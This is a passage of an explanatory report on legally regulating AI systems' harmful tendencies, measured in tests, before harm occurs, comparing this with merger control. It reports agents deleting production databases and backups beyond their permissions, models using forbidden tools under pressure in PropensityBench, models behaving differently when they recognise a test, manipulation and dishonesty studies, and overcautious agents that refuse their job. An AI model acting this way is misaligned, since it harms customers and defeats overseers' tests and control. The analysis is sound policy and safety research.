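# Regulating AI systems for harmful tendencies before harm occurs: lessons from merger control

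## Background: capability, tendency and harm as grounds for legal action

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) must decide what evidence is enough to step in. In much of everyday life, the law applies only after harm has occurred, when somebody has lost money or been hurt and a court decides who should pay. Some newer AI rules and proposals are based instead on how a system tends to behave in tests. They would let the state require a report or a delay, or even ban the system, before anything has gone wrong outside the laboratory.

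### One agent, three stages

Suppose a developer sells an AI agent that does an ordinary job, managing company servers. An agent is a language model (the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) with access to software tools, so it can run commands, move files and log in to other services as well as write text.

Before release, the developer's engineers set up a dummy company on a test server and tell the agent to delete every backup. It finds and deletes them. The agent therefore has the *capability*, meaning that it can delete backups when someone prompts and equips it to do its best. The engineers learn little from this test about how the agent will behave in ordinary use. A human administrator or a one-line script could delete the backups too.

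The engineers then run 1,000 tests in which nobody asks the agent to delete the backups. The tasks are routine, such as freeing up disk space or repairing a failed update, and doing them correctly leaves the backups intact. The agent leaves the backups alone in 998 runs and deletes them in 2. This result is evidence of a *propensity*, which is how likely a system is to behave in a given way in a given kind of situation. A propensity evaluation is a test that places a system in chosen situations and records how often it behaves that way.

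If customers give the agent 10,000 such tasks a day, even a rate of two in 1,000 would mean that it wipes somebody's backups about 20 times a day. This estimate depends heavily on the assumption that the agent behaves on customers' servers as it did in the tests.

Some weeks after release, the agent deletes the backups at a customer's site, and the customer finds out only when it needs them. The result is *harm*, an actual loss to a person or firm. If the customer had kept a spare copy elsewhere, the deletion would have been a near miss.

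Researchers make a similar distinction between capability and propensity. In *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) describe propensities as systematic tendencies in a model's behaviour. They give the example of a system that is very good at assigning staff to tasks but has a gender or age bias. It can produce the best allocation when those factors are absent, so its bad allocations come from the bias, not a lack of skill. In their experiments, capability and propensity together predicted models' behaviour better than either alone.

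The harm in the example is realistic. Fortune (2025) reported that in July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database during a freeze meant to prevent any changes, wiping out records on more than 1,200 executives. In a closer match to the example, on April 24, 2026, a coding agent called Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and backups of PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. The agent had hit a login problem while working in a test area, found a digital key in an unrelated file, and used it to run the deletion. The hosting company later restored the data, but until then some rental firms could not find the bookings of people who had come to collect their cars. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database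 and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in an international database of AI failures, classes the case as an incident rather than a hazard, with an AI-generated explanation that the harm was "realized, not just potential".

### What the law could do at each stage

A capability, such as being able to delete files, is a reason for precaution. The law might require the developer to notify a regulator, test the agent further, or make it ask a person before it deletes anything. The capability would be an odd reason for a ban, since an agent that could not delete files would be of little use on a server. The European Union's AI Act imposes duties based on capability. Under *Article 51*, as published online by the European Commission, a general-purpose model with "high impact capabilities" is classified as a model with systemic risk, which brings further obligations.

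Harm is the most familiar ground for legal action. The customer can sue, and a regulator may be able to impose a fine or order a repair. The founder of PocketOS said publicly within days that the firm had contacted lawyers. Article 55 of the AI Act, in the text published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also requires developers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents without undue delay. One small company's loss of its backups might not qualify as a serious incident.

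The 2 deletions in 1,000 tests are the contested case. A legislature could require the developer to disclose them, to delay release until the rate falls, or to sell the agent only with a lock on deletion. At the extreme, it could ban the agent. Both the developer and the regulator have reasonable arguments here. The developer will object that nobody has lost anything and that the state is acting on a forecast. The regulator can answer that the agent twice did something specific and damaging that no one had asked for, and that waiting for it to happen to a customer would achieve little beyond harming that customer.

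The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI already includes propensities among the possible sources of risk that developers should consider. Its *Safety & Security Chapter*, available in an online edition from the Future of Life Institute, lists them alongside a model's capabilities and its "affordances", such as the tools and systems it can access. Considering a tendency is a much weaker step than blocking a product because of it.

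### Six legal terms

Legal rules can apply before harm can occur (*ex ante*), as a driving test does, or after it has occurred (*ex post*), as a claim for damages does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes an "evidence dilemma" in choosing between them for AI, because early action may be useless or harmful, while waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed.

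A *legal trigger* is a fact that someone must show before a legal consequence follows. For the hypothetical agent, the trigger might be a tendency, such as deleting backups without being asked in more than 1 in 1,000 test runs. It could also be a capability or a loss.

A *rebuttable presumption* is a conclusion that the law draws from one proven fact unless the other side produces evidence against it. The AI Act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). Under the Act's *Article 52*, the developer has at most two weeks to notify the European Commission and may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk.

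The *burden of proof* determines which side must prove a fact, and so which side loses if the evidence is missing or evenly balanced. A presumption can shift only part of this burden. In American federal courts, the default in CustomsMobile's *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally* is that the party facing a presumption must produce some evidence in reply, but the burden of persuading the court stays with the party that had it originally. The AI Act is harsher on the developer, whose arguments fail unless it demonstrates that the model poses no systemic risk. Applied to the two deletions, the American rule would require the developer to produce some evidence, perhaps logs showing that the engineers had mislabelled the backups, but the regulator would still have to persuade the court. The European rule would require the developer to show that the agent was safe.

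The *standard of proof* is how probable a fact must appear before a decision-maker may act on it. Most American civil cases require only "50 percent plus", according to the court glossary reproduced in Public.Law's *standard of proof*, while criminal cases require proof beyond a reasonable doubt. "Clear and convincing" evidence is a standard between the two. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction *1.7 Burden of Proof—Clear and Convincing Evidence* requires such evidence to leave a firm belief that the claim is "highly probable".

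The choice of trigger and the choice of standard interact, as a calculation for the invented agent shows. Suppose a regulator initially treats every rate of backup deletion from 0 to 100 percent as equally likely, then sees 2 deletions in 1,000 runs.

- If the trigger is a true rate above 1 in 1,000, the probability that the agent exceeds it is about 92 percent. That satisfies the ordinary civil standard easily and perhaps the clear-and-convincing one.
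- If the trigger is 1 in 500, which is exactly the rate in the tests, the probability falls to about 68 percent. A civil court could still act, but few people would call that highly probable.
- If the trigger is 1 in 200, the probability is about 12 percent and the regulator loses under any standard.

The agent and the evidence are the same each time. All these figures also describe only the agent's rate in situations like the tests. Whether the rate holds at a customer's site is a question of *external validity*, the degree to which a test result holds outside the test. Running the same test another 10,000 times would not answer that question.

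### Why a model's tendencies are learned, and why they change

The invented agent contains no line of code telling it to delete backups that a programmer could find and remove. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that language models learn from data instead of following hand-written instructions. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material. Each time the model makes a mistake, an algorithm slightly adjusts its weights, which are the strengths of the connections inside it. In post-training, developers reward the outputs they want and penalise those they do not, alternating between training and testing until they are satisfied with the results. They then connect the model to tools and filters, release it, and continue to update it.

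An AI system's behaviour after training depends on the examples it was trained on and what the rewards happened to favour. An agent rewarded for freeing disk space could well learn to delete the largest files, which may include backups.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), a safety document for a coding model, describes a real example. OpenAI noticed that its coding models were more likely to attempt destructive actions when they came across edits a user had made while the models were working. It therefore trained the new model with a simulated user who repeatedly made conflicting edits, and rewarded the model for leaving those edits in place. This changed the tendency without OpenAI having to locate it inside the model. OpenAI also built a new test for destructive actions to check whether the training had worked.

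Training can therefore shift a tendency from one version to the next, sometimes on purpose. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its model GPT-6 Astra drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Anthropic likewise found reckless and destructive actions "substantially reduced" in Claude Opus 4.8 compared with Opus 4.7. In an automated audit of Claude Mythos 5.1, however, Anthropic recorded a "slight regression" in overall misbehaviour against the model it used for comparison. Such comparisons need care because, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns, the company's datasets and grading methods change over time, so scores from older documents are generally not directly comparable with new ones.

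Whether an AI agent causes harm also depends on its surroundings. At PocketOS, a powerful key had been left in a file, and the hosting service carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. Had either been different, the same model making the same guess might have done no damage. A figure such as 2 in 1,000 therefore applies only to one version of a model in one kind of setting, and a law that relied on it would have to say when the developer must test again. The EU's Code of Practice partly addresses this. Developers go through its risk assessment before releasing a model and again before a significant update, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University.

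### Merger control as a comparison

Competition authorities have acted on forecasts for decades. Under merger control, companies that plan a merger above a certain size notify a public authority, usually before they complete the deal, and wait while it reviews the plan. The authority predicts how the merger would affect prices, quality and choice, compared with a future in which the companies stay separate. If it predicts harm, the companies may offer to sell part of the business, or the authority may try to stop the deal, usually before any customer has paid a higher price because of it. In the United States, the authority generally has to persuade a court to block the merger. The European Commission can prohibit a merger itself, and the companies can then challenge the decision in the EU's courts.

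This makes merger control a useful source of lessons. The United States has required advance notice of large mergers since the 1970s, and courts and authorities have had to work out which facts should trigger suspicion, who must prove what, and how sure they need to be. Economists have also measured how prices changed after mergers that went ahead, so there is a record of when predictions about mergers' effects were right. AI regulators have had only a few years to build a similar record.

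The analogy between merger control and AI regulation is far from perfect. A merger happens once and nobody can rehearse it, whereas engineers can test the same AI agent 1,000 times in an afternoon, which should make the AI regulator's job easier. However, economists have a well-developed theory of why a firm with fewer rivals raises its prices, and no one has an equally strong theory of why a language model deletes backups. AI systems can also change substantially every few months, which companies usually do not. These differences could make the lessons of merger control too strict or too lenient for AI, so each lesson needs checking against them before it is applied.

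The question is when, if ever, a propensity evaluation should have legal force, and how much. For the invented agent, the evaluation could have no legal effect, or it could trigger a duty to tell the regulator about the two deletions, create a presumption that the developer must rebut, or lead to an order that keeps the agent off the market until the rate falls.

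## What an AI propensity is and how it is measured

Anyone who relies on a propensity evaluation in court has to say what the result is evidence of. "This agent tends to delete backups" seems to describe a property of the agent, much as "this glass is fragile" describes a property of a glass. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking, so its fragility can't be a record of what it has done. Philosophers call such properties *dispositions*. They have argued for decades about how to define them, and some of their difficult cases closely resemble problems in AI testing.

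### Finks, masks and mimics

On the simplest definition of a disposition, a glass is fragile if it would break when struck. David Lewis (1997) states the general form in *Finkish Dispositions*: a thing is disposed to respond in a certain way to a stimulus if and only if it would respond that way if the stimulus occurred. So the server agent is disposed to delete backups when the disk is full if a full disk would lead it to delete them. Testing for this looks easy, since an engineer can fill the disk and watch what the agent does.

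Lewis thought the definition was false and credited the philosopher C. B. Martin with refuting it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) recounts, Martin imagined a device, the "electro-fink", attached to a live wire, which is disposed to conduct electricity when a conductor touches it. The device detects the coming touch and makes the wire dead just in time, so anyone who tests the wire by touching it will conclude that it was dead all along. A fink can also do the reverse, making a dead wire live at the moment of the test. In both cases the triggering conditions change the disposition. Lewis pointed out that such a device need not be magical, since a fast circuit breaker does much the same thing.

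Mark Johnston described a different kind of interference, now known as a *mask*. A fragile glass wrapped in enough packing material will survive a blow, because the packing stops the blow from having its usual effect without changing the glass itself. Kroll's *Teleological Dispositions* (2017) gives the example of a poison that is still disposed to kill even if the person who swallowed it takes the antidote and lives.

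In other cases, called *mimics*, an object behaves as if it had a disposition it lacks. In an example from Lewis, a styrofoam dish makes a distinctive sound when struck, and a man who hates styrofoam is within earshot. If someone strikes the dish, he will tear it apart. So the dish would break if struck, even though it isn't fragile.

Philosophers have responded in several ways. Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen keep the simple definition but change the description of the glass. In their view, a packed glass is disposed to break when struck without the packing, not simply when struck. Lewis held that dispositions depend on a thing's internal properties, so two identical glasses must be equally fragile whatever surrounds them. He therefore looked for an internal property that would combine with the blow to cause the breaking, provided the glass kept that property for long enough. David Manley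 and Ryan Wasserman say a thing is disposed to break when struck if it would break in a suitable proportion of all the cases in which something strikes it. A packed glass qualifies because most of those cases involve no packing. Their account also explains how one glass can be more fragile than another, which a yes-or-no conditional can't do.

### A model that recognises the test

Suppose the agent deletes backups when a customer's disk fills up, but not when it recognises that it is being tested (evaluation awareness). Is its tendency finkish or masked?

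The model's recognition that it is being tested is closer to a mask than to a fink in Lewis's sense, because running a test doesn't alter the model's weights, so whatever inside the model leads to the deletions is still there throughout. But packing material sits outside the glass, whereas the recognition happens inside the model, and philosophers disagree about whether a thing can block its own disposition. Choi argues that a glass is not fragile if it has a built-in property that would remove its brittleness at the moment of impact. Others, including Randolph Clarke and Michael Fara, have criticised that view.

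For the agent, the dispute matters less than it first appears. If its own recognition stopped it every time a disk filled up, nobody would lose any backups, and few customers would care whether the tendency was called absent or blocked. But the recognition stops it only in tests, so both camps can agree that the agent deletes backups when the disk is full unless something suggests a test. The engineers measured what it does when something suggests a test, but they needed to measure what it does otherwise.

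A test can also make a model look more harmful than it is. A model might treat an obviously staged scenario as fiction and play the villain, deleting files that it would never touch at a real company. A regulator who acted on that result would be acting against a harmless model, which is a false positive.

### Propensity as a conditional rate

The definition of a propensity should include the situation. A propensity can be written as P(behaviour | situation), the probability of the behaviour given the situation. A probability suits language models because they usually pick their words partly at random, so the same model can act differently in two runs of an identical task.

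This is close to Manley and Wasserman's proposal and shares one of its difficulties. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes how hard it is to make sense of a "proportion" of cases when there are infinitely many of them and some ought to count for more than others. AI testers face the same problem on a smaller scale. If half of the test servers are almost out of space, the agent may delete backups far more often than if only a tenth of them are. Both rates can be correct, because they describe different mixes of situations. Unlike metaphysicians, testers can copy the mix found in real customers' logs. A legal rule that set a maximum rate without specifying the mix would let the developer choose one that produces a low rate.

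The behaviour must be defined just as carefully. Philosophers distinguish everyday disposition words, such as "fragile", from descriptions that state both the trigger and the response, such as "disposed to break when struck". "Deceptive" and "power-seeking" are words like "fragile", so someone has to specify a trigger and a response before anyone can count how often the behaviour occurs. Reasonable people may specify them differently.

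Some developers also include a cause in the definition. Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, describes unsafe propensities as tendencies that emerge without explicit teaching and conflict with the model's intended use or safety standards. This definition suits engineers looking for unexpected behavior, but a law that used it would miss harmful tendencies that developers trained deliberately, such as an agent's tendency to delete competitors' files. Defining a propensity only by how often the behavior occurs would cover these tendencies as well as unintended ones.

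### From a rate to expected harm

A rate on its own doesn't tell a regulator how much damage to expect. That takes four numbers:

expected harm = number of uses × share of uses in that situation × rate × average severity

Suppose customers give the invented agent one million tasks a day, and 1 percent of these are the kind in which it sometimes deletes backups. At a rate of 2 in 1,000, it would delete backups 20 times a day, as before. If the average loss is $5,000, the expected harm is $100,000 a day. A rival agent whose deletion rate is ten times as high, but which gets only 10,000 tasks a day, would do a tenth of that damage. The rival would therefore do less harm despite its worse propensity, at least until it found more customers.

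Tests supply only the third number. The first two are forecasts about the market, and the fourth depends on things like whether customers keep backups. The formula also has to be calculated separately for each situation and the results added. If the agent's deletions happened mostly at small firms without backups, a severity figure averaged over all customers would be much too low.

Suppose the developer then retrains the agent, runs 3,000 new tests and sees no deletions. The true rate could be zero, or it could be too low to show up in 3,000 tests. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no deletions is (1 − *p*)^3,000. This chance is 5 percent when *p* is about 0.1 percent and smaller when *p* is higher, so statisticians call 0.1 percent the 95 percent upper bound. A shortcut often called the rule of three approximates this bound by dividing 3 by the number of tests.

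For a popular agent with 100 million relevant uses, a bound of 0.1 percent permits up to 100,000 deletions. The tests give no reason to expect that many, but they can't rule it out either. Lowering the bound to 1,000 deletions would take 300,000 clean runs, and lowering it to a single deletion would take 300 million, three times the number of uses.

Even this assumes that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs are 30 scenarios repeated 100 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends almost entirely on the scenario, the developer has closer to 30 trials. The rule of three then gives a bound of 10 percent of scenarios.

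It is much easier to prove by testing alone that a system is bad than that it is good, which matters for law when one side has to prove its case. Three hundred deletions in 3,000 varied runs would show that the agent has a high deletion rate in those tests, and the runs might take an afternoon. No practical number of runs without a deletion could show that the rate is low enough for a product used hundreds of millions of times.

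### PropensityBench: measuring choices under pressure

Rare behaviour is hard to observe, so researchers often build situations that make it common. *Thinking about propensity evaluations*, a forum post from early 2024, described propensity evaluations as tests of which kinds of behaviour a model prioritises over others. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) applied this idea on a large scale by giving models a choice between a safe tool and a harmful one.

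Each scenario gives the model a job and two simulated tools for doing it. The instructions forbid one of the tools and explain the damage it would do. Whenever the model calls the permitted tool correctly, it gets an error message about a fault elsewhere in the system, worded so that the model won't try to fix it. The model can keep trying, give up, or use the forbidden tool.

If the model resists, it receives up to twelve messages that press it increasingly hard for results. The early ones come from automated systems and the last from executives or board members. Each of the 979 scenarios has six versions, one for each type of pressure: deadlines, financial losses, scarce computing resources, threats to replace the model, offers of greater authority, and hints that nobody is checking. The resulting 5,874 tasks cover cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and "self-proliferation",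 meaning attempts by a model to copy itself, gather resources or escape control.

The score is the percentage of scenarios in which the model uses the forbidden tool at any point. Sehwag and colleagues tested twelve models, all since replaced by newer ones. The results for five of them, with the average for all twelve, were:

| Model | No pressure (%) | Under pressure (%) | Under pressure, harmless-sounding tool name (%) |
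|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 2.2 | 10.5 | 40.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 3.6 | 12.2 | 47.1 |
| OpenAI o4-mini | 7.8 | 15.8 | 59.3 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.7 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37.1 | 79.0 | 84.3 |
| Average of all 12 | 18.6 | 46.9 | 64.2 |

Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash have practically the same scores without pressure, so a regulator who saw only those scores would treat them alike. Under pressure, one used the forbidden tool in about an eighth of the scenarios and the other in more than three quarters. This is good evidence that a single number can't describe a model's propensity unless it is reported with the situation in which it was measured.

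The last column shows the effect of renaming the forbidden tools. In one scenario, the researchers changed a tool's name from "force_privilege_escalation_for_log_access" to "enable_direct_log_access_mode", but kept its function and the warning in the instructions the same. Across all the scenarios, changes like this raised o4-mini's score almost fourfold. Lack of knowledge doesn't explain the models' behavior, since they answered "no" more than 99 percent of the time when asked whether they were allowed to use the forbidden tools. Developers can easily game a safety score that depends this heavily on a tool's name, because they usually choose the names.

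Scores also varied by subject. On average, models used the forbidden tool in 34.1 percent of biosecurity scenarios and 55.5 percent of cybersecurity ones. The gap was wider for o4-mini, which used it in 4.3 percent of biosecurity scenarios and 31.3 percent of cybersecurity ones.

Sehwag and colleagues also compared each model's score with its rating on LMArena, a widely used measure of general ability, and found a correlation of only about 0.10. They conclude that propensity is largely independent of general capability. The paper describes the figure in one place as a link between capability and propensity and in another as a link between capability and safety, which would reverse its sign, but this matters little when the correlation is so close to zero. With only twelve models, however, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.5 to +0.6, so the result does not show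 that the two are unrelated. The individual cases are more persuasive. Gemini 2.5 Pro was among the most capable models in the group and had the highest score under pressure, while Claude Sonnet 4, also highly rated, had one of the lowest, and a regulator could not have inferred either result from a capability test.

The 46.9 percent average comes from tasks that models could finish only by breaking the rules. The pressure could continue for as many as 156 turns, and a single use of the forbidden tool at any point counted. The average therefore does not predict how often models misbehave at work. Using it in the expected-harm formula would require knowing what share of real tasks are like these, which the benchmark does not provide.

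The design also separates propensity from capability imperfectly. The two tools were supposed to be equivalent, but a model had to collect information from other tools before it could use the safe one, while the harmful one required no inputs. A weak model might have used the harmful tool partly because it was easier.

### When more of a tendency is not worse

PropensityBench treats the harmful choice as something to reduce to zero. For many tendencies, having too little of the tendency is also a problem. An agent that never deletes anything can't free up disk space, and a model that answers only when it is certain will withhold many correct answers.

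Romero-Alvarado and colleagues built a mathematical model around this. They started from item response theory, which examiners use to relate a person's ability to their chance of answering a question correctly. The standard formula is

P(success) = σ(*a*(θ − *b*)), where σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*))

Here θ is the person's ability, *b* is the difficulty of the question and *a* sets how steep the curve is. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. As ability increases, the curve rises towards 1 and never falls, because more ability doesn't make a person worse at arithmetic.

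For propensities, they multiply two such curves together, one rising and one falling:

P(success) = *A* × σ(*a*(θ − *L*)) × σ(*a*(*U* − θ))

θ is now the strength of the tendency, and *L* and *U* are the lower and upper limits of an "ideal band" for the task. The result is shaped like a hill. The factor *A* and an adjustment to the steepness make sure that success is certain in the middle of the band and roughly a coin-toss at either edge. If *U* is moved off to infinity, so that there is no such thing as too much, the formula turns back into the ordinary ability curve.

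One of their examples offers a choice of $10 for certain, a 50 percent chance of $30, or a 1 percent chance of $500. These are worth $10, $15 and $5 on average, so the 50 percent chance is best. A very cautious system takes the certain $10, and a reckless one takes the 1 percent chance of $500. On a scale where higher numbers mean more caution, the band for this question runs from −3 to 1. With a starting steepness of 1, a system at −1 always answers correctly, one at 1 does so about 54 percent of the time, and one at 3 about 4 percent of the time.

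To measure a real model, the researchers had GPT-4.1, another language model, estimate the band for each question from written guidelines. They then found the value of θ that best explained which questions the tested model got right and wrong. They did this for four tendencies: a preference for red or blue, attitude to risk, introversion, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about.

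Such measurements are useful if they help on tasks that were not used to make them. The researchers took six existing benchmarks, including questions from the SAT and a law school entrance exam, and trained a program to predict which questions each of twelve models would get right. They trained it on five of the benchmarks, tested it on the sixth, and repeated this until each benchmark had been left out once. For ten of the twelve models, the program predicted better when it had information about both the capabilities and the propensities that each question called for than when it had information about capabilities alone. The average gain was 0.019 in AUROC, the chance that the program ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure, which means it ordered about two more pairs in every hundred correctly. When the test questions came from the same benchmarks as the training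 questions, the gain was too small to distinguish from chance.

Propensity measurements can carry over to new tasks, as a legal rule would require, but they helped only a little here. The tasks were also exam questions with right answers, which are very different from situations where an agent might delete backups. The ideal band is probably more useful to a regulator. If the law punishes only excess, developers have a strong incentive to push a model's propensity below the band, and customers would then get an agent that is safe mainly because it refuses to do its job.

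### Manipulation that does not work

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) separates propensity from efficacy. *Propensity* is how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and *efficacy* is how far people change their beliefs or behaviour after talking to it. An attempt at manipulation can fail, so the harmful act is easier to tell apart from its result than when a model deletes a file and the loss follows almost automatically.

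The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, ran nine experiments with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Two groups discussed a public policy, an investment or a health supplement with the model Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of winning them over to one side. For one group, the researchers told the model to use specific manipulative techniques. For the other, they gave it only the goal and told it not to deceive anyone. A third group read cards with one-sided arguments instead of talking to an AI. Afterwards, participants could back their opinions with small commitments, such as signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

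In the conversations about public policy, the model used at least one of eight techniques, such as appeals to fear or false urgency, in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to manipulate and in 8.8 percent when given only the goal. The two versions did not differ significantly in how far they changed people's opinions or actions, although both changed them more than the cards did on most measures. In the finance and health experiments, however, telling the model to manipulate raised some measures of belief change. People were less likely to come to agree with the model when it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely when it disparaged others. These last two findings are only correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons they made.

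In the expected-harm formula, "average severity" has to include attempts that have no effect, so a model that manipulates three times as often doesn't necessarily do three times the harm. The experiment can't show how much harm either version would do, because a change of opinion isn't an injury and some participants may have responded to good arguments. Akbulut and colleagues argue that manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, because it tries to bypass their reasoning. A legislator who agrees could make the propensity itself the legal trigger, while one who cares only about results would also need evidence that the manipulation works.

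### Hard cases for the definition

A tendency that appears only when a user asks for it can still belong to the model, because models differ a great deal under the same instructions. Meta tested its model on MASK, a set of 1,000 scenarios that press a model to contradict its own knowledge in order to satisfy a request. Judged on its final answers alone, Meta's model answered honestly in 44.8 percent of the cases where the testers could establish that knowledge. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b did so in 87.3 percent, and since the requests were identical, the difference must come from the systems.

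The definition addresses this by including the instruction in the situation. The meaning of a test result then depends on how much of the behavior the instruction specified. If a user says "delete every backup" and the agent does it, the test shows capability and obedience. If the user says "free up some space" and the agent deletes the backups, the agent chose the means itself, and most people who worry about propensities have that kind of choice in mind. The manipulation experiment had one condition of each type. Tests with explicit instructions can still matter to a regulator, who may want to know how often a model refuses. A rate can't show whether the user should share the blame.

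**A tendency can belong to the product built around the model.** Meta also rewrote the standing instructions that its model receives before each conversation, telling it to state what it knows and to think through any conflict between that and the request. The model's honesty on final answers rose from 44.8 to 56.8 percent without any change to its weights. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues found that instructions could similarly shift models' attitudes to risk. For most of their models, the measured attitude closely followed the level of caution the researchers had asked for.

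A "model's propensity" is therefore shorthand for the propensity of a model with particular instructions, tools and safeguards. The old argument about packing material applies to those safeguards. Suppose the server agent tries to delete backups in 2 runs out of 1,000, but the product includes a lock that stops it every time. Choi's view implies that the product isn't disposed to delete backups, while Lewis's implies that the model inside it still is. Lewis imagined a sorcerer who likes a fragile glass and watches over it, ready to cast a protective spell the moment anybody hits it. He insisted that the glass was just as fragile as the others from the same production line. A developer who monitors an agent and steps in at the first sign of trouble is in the sorcerer's position.

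The two descriptions are useful to different people. A customer who buys the locked product needs to know how often the model completes a deletion. A regulator deciding whether the developer may sell the model to other companies, or publish its weights for anyone to download, needs to know how often the model attempts a deletion with the lock off. Meta published the weights of its model, so anyone who runs it can leave out the instructions that made it more honest.

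Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, can add or remove a tendency. Lewis remarked that dispositions come and go, and that people can cause these changes. For example, a glassblower heats a new joint and cools it slowly to make it less fragile. His version of the simple definition therefore applied to a thing *at a particular time*. Likewise, an agent needs to be tested again after retraining.

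Published weights make this harder, because strangers can do the retraining. Meta left malicious fine-tuning out of its assessment, assuming that a malicious user would not be an expert in developing language models. On the definition used here, a model that behaves well today should not count as having a dangerous propensity just because a hobbyist could make it dangerous over a weekend, as a tough glass isn't fragile just because somebody could make it so by heating it. How easily the rate changes is a separate property, which testers could measure, for instance, by recording how many training examples it takes to push the agent above 1 deletion in 1,000 runs. A law meant to cover that risk would have to name it separately, since a test of the model's behaviour on the day of release would miss it.

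## How current AI laws and bills treat harmful tendencies

None of the main AI laws and bills in the European Union and the United States sets a maximum rate for a harmful behaviour, whereas food law limits the bacteria in milk. The developer of the invented server agent would find no limit in them to compare with its 2 deletions in 1,000 runs. The texts do mention tendencies, usually as one consideration among several. In some of the American texts, the definition that covers a tendency excludes the tests most likely to reveal it.

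### Capability first in the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets extra duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3(65) defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of such models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale through the businesses that build on them. High-impact capabilities are those that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A harmful tendency does not bring a model under these rules, however severe it is. In a statement published by artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who led the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice called capabilities the core component of the definition and said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would be covered.

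Deleting backups takes no advanced ability, so the server agent's developer can argue that the risk isn't specific to high-impact capabilities. That argument is good if the underlying model is mediocre, but weaker if a million firms let the agent run their servers unsupervised because it is one of the most capable available.

### Ten propensities in the Code of Practice

The Code details what the Act requires of these companies. Independent experts wrote it, and the Commission published it on July 10, 2025. Companies that sign can show that they comply with the Act by following the Code, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed. xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter, and Meta is not listed as a signatory. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act and show its compliance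 another way.

In an appendix to the safety chapter, Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, list ten propensities as possible sources of systemic risk:

1. misalignment with human intent
2. misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
3. a tendency to use capabilities harmfully, for example to manipulate or deceive
4. a tendency to "hallucinate" (make things up), produce misinformation or obscure where information came from
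5. discriminatory bias
6. unreliable performance
7. "lawlessness"
8. "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to having its goals changed, or "power-seeking"
9. "colluding" with other AI models or systems
10. poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems

This is a mixed list. Unreliable performance looks more like a lack of capability than a tendency, and "misalignment with human values" is as hard to count as "fragile".

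The Code's entry on lawlessness defines it as acting without reasonable regard for the legal duties that "similarly situated persons" would have, or for the legally protected interests of the people affected. An AI system has no legal duties of its own, so the definition uses those of a human in the same position. A human administrator who wiped a client's only backups while tidying a disk would probably have broken a contract or been negligent, so the agent's two deletions look lawless even if no statute mentions backups. The Code sets no threshold for deciding whether two lapses in 1,000 runs make the model itself lawless.

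A developer considers the propensities when it identifies the systemic risks its model poses. It lists possible risks to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights and society, then considers the possible sources of each, including the model's tendencies, capabilities, tools and number of users. The final list always includes four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Loss of control depends heavily on tendencies. The Code describes it as humans losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, and lists deception and power-seeking among its possible causes.

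The developer must then evaluate the model, including its propensities, to the Code's standards of rigour, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. It normally decides this by defining tiers of increasing risk. Under Measure 4.1, developers must define the tiers by capability and "may additionally incorporate model propensities". They can use other kinds of criteria where tiers don't suit a risk, but the four compulsory risks, including loss of control, must have tiers defined by capability.

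Suppose the agent's developer has a tier for models that can disable a company's backups unaided. The agent reached that tier when the engineers told it to delete everything, so the two unrequested deletions don't affect its classification. The developer could instead reserve the tier for models that can do this *and* do it unasked more than once in 10,000 runs. The Code permits either definition. Under the capability-only definition, a low deletion rate may even help the developer, who can cite it as a reason the model is safe enough to sell despite its capability, although a thousand runs would be weak evidence for that.

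The developer must take its test results into account whichever tiers it picks, and leave a safety margin for uncertainty in those results. If the risk is not acceptable, the developer may not go ahead. It must withhold, restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, add safeguards, and assess the risk again. A measured tendency could therefore keep a model off the European market, but the developer writes the criterion for that decision.

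The developer also bears the burden at this stage. It must send the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, a report justifying in detail why it considers the risks acceptable. If further training materially changes the model's propensities in a way that undermines this justification, the developer must repeat the full assessment before releasing the changed version. This is the clearest case in the Code where a change in a model's tendencies can require a new assessment even if its capabilities stay the same.

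### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

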